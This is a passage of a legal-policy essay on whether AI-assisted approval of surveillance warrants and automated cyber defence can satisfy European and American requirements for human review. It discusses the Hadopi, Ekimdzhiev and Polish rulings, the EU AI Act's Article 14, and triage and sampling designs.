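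AI could weaken King's argument by shortening the planning. If a system identifies a target from drone footage and recommends a strike within minutes, there may never be a list of names for a judge to examine. Alternatively, a system might produce thousands of names well in advance, leaving the court enough time to review any one of them but not all of them.

### Attacks at AI speed

The strongest case for letting AI systems act without human approval is probably the defence of computer networks. An attacking AI system can probe a network, find a weakness and move from one machine to the next without stopping. The argument is that defenders who need a judge's approval before each response will lose, so governments need systems that respond on their own.

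Organisations can do much of the work of stopping an attack before it begins, though. They can install updates and protect passwords weeks ahead, and a government that has neglected this work will face many emergencies it could have avoided.

This doesn't refute the argument, because many organisations neglect these precautions, and the attacks that succeed despite them may be the most serious. But the owner of a network can already disconnect its own machines without asking a judge. Approval matters mainly when the state wants to act on somebody else's computer, and then there is often more time than the speed of the attack suggests. In April 2021 the US Justice Department announced that a court had let the FBI remove attackers' tools from hundreds of private computers that ran Microsoft's email server software. Microsoft had disclosed the attacks six weeks earlier. The attackers had moved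 quickly, but their tools stayed on the machines long enough for a judge to consider the plan.

Probably only a few state actions need both outside consent and a response within seconds. That number could grow if attackers' systems become able to finish an attack before anyone notices.

### When urgency becomes routine

An emergency exception can cover more cases when ordinary approval slows down. The American test is whether the government could, with due diligence, get a court order in time. If AI-driven requests lengthened the court's queue from a week to a month, every wiretap needed within that month could pass the test, even though the threats were no more urgent. More wiretaps would then start without prior approval because there were too few reviewers.

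The deadlines for approving actions afterwards have also tended to get longer. Congress originally gave the Attorney General 24 hours to apply to the surveillance court, then extended this to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008. During the pandemic, Britain gave commissioners nine working days instead of three to decide on urgent warrants, but the limit has since returned to three.

Later approval doesn't save any reviewing time either. If British urgent warrants rose tenfold along with everything else, there would be about 8,300 a year. That is more than all the cases the commissioners considered in 2024, and each would have a deadline of a few days. British police overused the urgent grade for phone records until IPCO complained. An approving body could discourage this by publishing each agency's refusal rate and the share of its requests marked urgent, and by requiring deletion after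 every refusal, as the AI Act does. Agencies would then gain much less from falsely claiming urgency.

For defensive actions that officials can undo, a better answer is to approve the limits in advance, so that a human can take weeks to consider them and the system can still respond in seconds. A judge could let a system block traffic or isolate infected machines, but not read messages or delete files. The judge could also exempt hospitals and emergency services, and have each block expire after 24 hours unless a person renewed it.

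These limits should include the system's rate of action, because a faulty system can repeat one mistake very quickly. If it may take at most $r$ actions an hour and a person checks them every $T$ hours, the number that nobody has reviewed can never exceed

$$N = rT$$

If a system makes 200 blocks an hour and is checked every two hours, it makes 400 blocks between checks. At a 1% error rate, about four of them would be wrong. If the system failed completely, at most 400 would be wrong before the next check.

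Advance approval has the same drawback as Section 702, because the judge approves a method and never considers the individual company that loses its connection. That seems acceptable when the company finds out at once and can get the block lifted within hours. It is much harder to accept for secret surveillance, where the target can't complain, or for breaking into an attacker's server, which may be a hijacked machine in a clinic. Agencies will be tempted to describe these operations as defensive too, so the judge has to define the permitted actions by what the system does to a machine, whatever the purpose.

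## What courts and statutes require of a human approval

Suppose software screens a million requests, a judge reads the 50,900 it flags, and the other 949,100 go ahead. A legislature might accept this arrangement, but a court may later have to decide whether anyone approved the 949,100. The most relevant rulings come from the Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law, and the European Court of Human Rights, a separate body that applies the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention also binds Britain.

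### The French copyright agency

In France, organisations that represent copyright holders look for people sharing films and music illegally and record their IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. They send the addresses to Hadopi, a public agency, which asks internet companies for the subscribers' names. Hadopi sends a subscriber a first warning, then a second if the sharing continues. After a third report, it can send a formal letter and refer the case to prosecutors.

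Four campaign groups challenged this system. The French court that heard the case told the Court of Justice of the European Union that Hadopi sends so many warnings that reviewing each request for a name beforehand would make the work impossible. The Court of Justice answered in April 2024 in *La Quadrature du Net e.a* (2024). It sat as a full court, which EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025) describes as rare.

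Under the ruling, whether a request needs prior review depends on how much it could reveal. If it could let officials draw precise conclusions about someone's private life, a court or an independent administrative body must review the request first. If officials learn only who holds an IP address, and can't connect the name with that person's communications, the intrusion is normally not serious and they don't need approval. Internet companies must also keep names, IP addresses and other data strictly apart so that nobody can combine them into a profile.

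Hadopi's first two warnings therefore need no outside approval. By the third report, however, the agency could connect one person with several works whose titles might reveal something sensitive, such as a sexual or political interest. So an independent reviewer must consent before Hadopi makes that connection for someone who has already had two warnings.

The judges acknowledged that this arrangement also helped with the volume of requests, because most of Hadopi's requests come at the earlier stages. So volume had some influence on where they required review. But they had already decided that the earlier requests were not serious intrusions, and nothing in the ruling suggests that they would have exempted serious intrusions from review because there were too many of them.

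The judges rejected the French government's fallback argument that software could do any review the court required. The government had described the task as purely objective, a matter of checking that each report contained the necessary information. According to the English text published in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-470/21 / Judgment* (2024), the review "cannot be entirely automated". The judges held that a reviewer has to balance the needs of an investigation against a person's privacy, and that only a human being can do this. They added that a person is needed all the more when officials process data automatically and on a large scale, which undercuts the government's argument from volume.

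The ruling also shows that checking for completeness would not be enough, because the reviewer has to judge what the evidence suggests. If it suggests only gross negligence by a subscriber, which is a minor offence, the reviewer must refuse access that would reveal precise details of the subscriber's private life. If it suggests deliberate copyright infringement, which a country may treat as serious crime, the reviewer should allow the access.

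The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that automated checks can verify some of the information in a report, as long as people with the necessary independence and powers also check it. It separately required an independent body to test the whole data system regularly, partly because automated processing produces false matches.

La Quadrature du Net, one of the groups that brought the case, argues in *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) that the judges considerably weakened their earlier case law and authorised mass automated access to people's identities, for petty purposes and without a court's prior review. This fairly describes the first two warnings but not the third stage. The criticism matters more for AI than for file-sharing, because a system that seeks only names could send millions of requests without any approval. But under the judges' reasoning about the third stage,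 a government would need approval before its system combined small pieces of information, because together they can add up to a serious intrusion.

The ruling gives much less guidance on how carefully the human must review. A review would not be entirely automated even if an official clicked "approve" every ten seconds. The human rights court has said more about reviewers who sign without thinking.

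### Bulgaria's one-page warrants

Under Bulgarian law, only the president of a court or an authorised deputy can approve secret surveillance. For requests made outside criminal proceedings, the judge has 48 hours to decide, and the agency must enclose the material behind its request. Two lawyers and two organisations complained that judges were not applying these safeguards. The European Court of Human Rights agreed in *Ekimdzhiev and Others v. Bulgaria* in January 2022, and the judgment became final that April.

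By then about half of Bulgaria's surveillance warrants came from a single court, the Specialised Criminal Court, which tried organised crime cases. It received 13 or 14 applications a day in 2018, and only its president and two deputies could decide them. Its judges issued one-page warrants general enough to fit any request. Only the application number and the type of offence, named in the operative part, tied each warrant to a case.

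Bulgarian judges disagreed about whether this was acceptable. In 2019 the Specialised Criminal Court itself examined 19 such warrants, could not tell whether anyone had reviewed the applications, and excluded the evidence. An appeal court overturned that decision in 2021, holding that a judge only had to check whether a request met the formal requirements and need not comment on the evidence. Another appeal court had accepted templates in 2014, reasoning that the reasons for granting a request don't vary in practice, unlike the reasons for refusing one.

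The European Court of Human Rights disagreed. It called reasons written at the time "a vital safeguard against abusive surveillance", because even short ones show that the judge has considered whether the intrusion is justified and proportionate. A missing explanation doesn't prove that the judge failed to read the file, the court conceded, but three other facts gave it serious misgivings:

- The judges had a heavy workload, and Bulgaria's own oversight bureau had repeatedly warned that the Specialised Criminal Court lacked the staff to process its applications properly.
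- Judges across the country approved a high share of requests.
- The appeal court had told judges that they need only check the formalities.

Workload therefore counted against the Bulgarian government. A state that gives three people more files than they can read can't use their workload as an excuse, because that workload is part of the evidence that nobody read the files.

The court didn't say how many applications are too many, and the Bulgarian figures would be a poor basis for a limit. Thirteen or 14 applications a day, shared among three judges, is between four and five each, fewer than the average of about seven for a British commissioner. But the Bulgarian judges were also running a court, while a British commissioner's days are set aside for oversight work.

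The approval rate is the weakest evidence of the three facts. Bulgarian judges approved 98% of applications in 2014, 78% in 2017 and 93% in 2020. Britain's commissioers approve more than 99%, so if a 93% rate were enough to condemn an approving body, very few would pass. The court treated the rate only as support for what the blank warrants already suggested. It also had evidence that judges had approved bad requests. A president of the Sofia City Court had been convicted of deliberately authorising surveillance for longer than the law allowed, and a minister told parliament in 2021 that at least 123 protesters had been watched on warrants from the Specialised Criminal Court.

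The judgment is less convincing on whether busy judges can write reasons for every approval. It cites the Sofia City Court, whose judges gave no reasons until April 2015 but began explaining every decision that August, despite short deadlines. The European judges concluded that giving reasons is "not unachievable in practice". But the Sofia court's caseload fell sharply at about the same time, as the work moved to the Specialised Criminal Court. It issued 2,298 warrants in 2014, 837 in 2015 and 90 in 2016. Its judges showed that they could give reasons for a couple of warrants a week, which is weak evidence that a court facing thousands could do the same.

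When reviewers have to explain only their refusals, approving is easier than refusing. Requiring them to explain approvals too would remove some of that difference, but it would also take time, and reviewers with full queues would be tempted to use a template, as the Bulgarian judges did.

### Poland's missing test

Five Poles, including the chair of the Warsaw bar, brought a similar case. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found three violations of the right to private life, according to its summary of the ruling, *Right to respect for private life of applicants who complained* (2024). Polish law required a court to approve most secret surveillance, but did not require that court to confirm that there was reasonable suspicion against the target or to look for evidence of it. The European judges were not convinced that approval on those terms could limit surveillance to what was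 necessary.

The summary doesn't discuss workload, approval rates or missing reasons. However, Poland's data protection authority, UODO, has complained that Polish courts give no reasons when they grant a police request. UODO considers this inconsistent with European standards and has relied on the ruling to press for reform.

Bulgaria's judges had a proper legal test but apparently didn't apply it. Poland's judges were not required to ask whether there was reasonable suspicion, the central question, however long they spent on each file. Extra reviewers would therefore do little for a country with Poland's problem. An AI assistant might even make it worse, because software built to check what the statute requires would not check for reasonable suspicion either.

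The judges also wanted Poland to supplement the first approval with later checks, such as judicial review at the request of people who suspect they were watched, and a separate review by an independent body. They found another violation in Poland's anti-terrorism law, which let the head of the security agency start surveillance of foreigners without any independent approval for the first three months.

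### Statutory tests of human involvement

Legislators have also tried to define how much a person must contribute to a software-assisted decision. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, treats a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act sets no minimum review time or rejection rate for the person involved.

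Failing this test doesn't usually make a decision unlawful, but it gives the person affected certain rights, such as to be told about the decision and to ask for a human to reconsider it. These rights are of little use to the target of secret surveillance. Police can withhold them to protect an investigation, provided a human reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates AI systems rather than individual decisions. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. High-risk systems include many police tools, as well as systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, but not some narrow procedural tools. An assistant that assesses whether the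 evidence supports a wiretap would probably be covered, while one that sorts files by date would not.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to overrule the system, but not that they review every result. When a system identifies someone from biometric data such as faces, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can exempt the police. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for police and court uses.

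Neither test covers the intelligence agencies' national security work. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes. In Britain, the agencies come under a separate part of data protection law, where the new test of meaningful involvement doesn't apply. The European Convention has no such exclusion, and the judges in the Bulgarian case examined surveillance on national security grounds in the same way. For MI5's warrants, the Convention and the Investigatory Powers Act therefore matter far more than either of the newer laws.

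### A judge who reads an AI summary

A judge who uses an AI summary to navigate a file, then checks the evidence and decides, should satisfy both European courts. The French ruling expressly allows automated checks alongside human ones. Legal staff already summarise files for judges, and neither court has objected to such help.

It is undecided whether a judge may read only the summary. The Bulgarian ruling requires a judge to have properly reviewed both the application and the supporting material, which suggests that the summary alone is not enough. But the ruling concerned approving judges who may have read nothing, and reading a detailed summary with links to the evidence is much better than that.

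A ruling on credit scores suggests where the limit might be. SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans, argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. A bank employee did take the final decision, as *Case C-634/21 OQ v. Land Hessen*, a commentary on the ruling, points out. But the Court of Justice held in 2023 that the score was itself an automated decision, because the bank relied on it heavily. A low score led to a refusal in almost all cases, according to *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law* (Biltgen, 2024), a speech by one of the court's judges.

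By the same reasoning, if a judge almost always follows an assistant's recommendation, the recommendation could be the real decision. The ruling interprets the EU's general data protection law, which doesn't cover police investigations, so it is only an analogy. Its reasoning would also be hard to apply to approving bodies. British commissioners refuse so few requests that they would nearly always agree with an assistant that recommended approval, even if they ignored it and read every page. A court would need other evidence, such as whether the judge opened the documents.

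In an older case, Spain refused entry to two Algerians married to Spanish citizens because German officials had entered alerts about them in a shared European database, without giving reasons. Biltgen recounts that the Court of Justice held the refusals unlawful in 2006 because Spanish officials should have found out whether either Algerian was a real threat. An approving body that approved or refused requests because of an unexplained risk score would face the same objection.

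AI also weakens written reasons, the safeguard on which the Bulgarian ruling depends most. They are good evidence that a judge has thought about a case only if the judge had to think to write them. A language model could produce a page of specific, plausible reasons for each of ten thousand warrants, and every page would look better than what the Bulgarian judges signed. In Sofia, the agencies had often drafted the warrants themselves, which court officials later listed among the failings. Reasons drafted by a model and signed unread should also fail as evidence that the judge considered the case, but a court would find them much harder to detect than a template. The judge's own notes, or a provisional decision recorded before the AI's advice appears, would be better evidence.

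### A judge who sees only flagged requests

The European case law can seem to support this design, because it often requires human review only of what a computer flags. In 2020 the Court of Justice allowed automated analysis of everyone's communications records during a serious threat to national security, but required a person to re-examine each match before officials act against anyone. In 2022 it imposed a similar rule on the screening of airline passengers. Biltgen reports that about five in six people whom that screening identified in 2018 and 2019 were wrong matches, so the human check was essential. If the person and the computer disagree, officials must prefer the person's conclusion.

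But a passenger whom the computer doesn't flag simply boards the plane. In the triage design, the computer flags doubtful requests, and the people targeted by unflagged requests have their phones tapped after an entirely automated review, with no judge involved. The design therefore fails wherever the French ruling requires prior review, however accurate the screen is, and it would probably fail under the Convention as well. A good catch rate might persuade a legislature, but the judges required a human to do the balancing in each serious case.

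The EU law at issue in the passenger ruling requires officials to screen passengers against criteria fixed in advance. The judges held that this excludes machine learning systems that change their own criteria without human review. They also worried that nobody could explain a match well enough for the passenger to challenge it. That law covers only air travel, so the ruling leaves open whether such a system could help sort surveillance requests.

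Two versions of triage do better. The approving body can refuse every request that no human reads, which prevents serious intrusions without a human decision but means many sound requests fail. A legislature can also set categories of requests in law instead of relying on a risk score. The French ruling drew such a line between requests for a name and the combination of names and titles. Many British requests for communications data are only for the identity of an account holder. EU judgments no longer bind Britain, but if its government wanted to shorten the queue, it could defend removing those requests more easily than letting software decide case by case which requests for phone locations need a reviewer.

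It is less clear what a court would do if a human spent only two minutes on each unflagged request. The process would not be entirely automated, but whether the review was real would depend on what the reviewer could find out in that time. The Bulgarian ruling gives good reason to be sceptical of signatures produced in bulk.

### A judge who reviews a sample

If a judge reviews 3,000 requests out of a million and the rest go ahead, 997,000 get no review. For serious intrusions, this sampling fails even more clearly than triage. The Court of Justice of the European Union requires review before access, except in duly justified emergencies, because a later check can't prevent an unjustified intrusion. Reviewing the sample beforehand doesn't protect the people affected by the other requests.

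Sampling is lawful, and sometimes almost compulsory, as an addition to any required approval. The French ruling requires a regular independent test that covers how reliably Hadopi's system detects offences, and a random sample is an obvious way to measure that. Sampling can also be used for requests that need no prior approval, where it may be the only outside check.

A government could try to avoid these rules by asking for approval of a whole programme instead of each request. The human rights court applies somewhat different principles to bulk interception, which the Bulgarian judgment treats as a separate context. The 2020 ruling on automated analysis also requires a court or independent body to review the decision to run the programme, but it keeps a human check on every match. It remains undecided how far a state could describe thousands of AI-selected wiretaps as one programme. Each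 wiretap would still target an identifiable person, so they look much more like the individual surveillance in the Bulgarian case.

### The American magistrate

In American law, the Fourth Amendment requires probable cause for a warrant. In *Johnson v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court held that a "neutral and detached magistrate" has to assess the evidence, because police officers are too eager to catch criminals to judge it fairly. In *Shadwick v. City of Tampa* (1972), the Court allowed court clerks who were not lawyers to issue some arrest warrants if they were neutral and capable of recognising probable cause. *Shadwick* would give only weak support to a government that argued good software meets both conditions, because the justices were comparing clerks with judges.

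Under American law, the three designs would fare much the same for a search that needs a warrant. A judge could use a summary, but each warrant needs its own finding of probable cause, so requests that no magistrate saw would fail. American law differs more on reasons, remedies and which requests need a warrant.

American judges generally don't have to explain why they granted a warrant. A later court looks at the officer's sworn statement and asks whether it gave the judge a substantial basis for finding probable cause. Under these rules, the blank Bulgarian warrants would not have failed merely because they lacked reasons, and three-minute reviews don't invalidate the Utah warrants. If a warrant is defective, *United States v. Leon* (1984) usually lets prosecutors use the evidence anyway if the police reasonably relied on the warrant. An exception applies when the magistrate wholly abandoned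 the judicial role, but a defendant would struggle to prove that about a judge who had an AI summary on screen.

The Fourth Amendment also covers fewer records than the European rulings do. Under *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the police don't need a warrant to learn which numbers someone dialled, because the caller has already shared them with the phone company. The Supreme Court limited this reasoning in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which requires a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location history. Congress has added its own approval requirements for many records but could remove them. It could therefore replace individual approval with sampling for lists of dialled numbers. The European rulings would not allow this if the lists revealed precise details of someone's private life.

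| Design | Serious intrusion under the European rulings | Name behind an IP address, under the French ruling | Search that needs an American warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads an AI summary | Passes if the judge also reviews the evidence; undecided if the judge reads only the summary | Passes, because no approval is needed | Probably passes if the judge makes the finding |
| Judge sees only flagged requests and the rest go ahead | Fails for the rest | Passes | Fails for the rest |
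| Judge reviews a sample and the rest go ahead | Fails for the rest | Passes | Fails for the rest |
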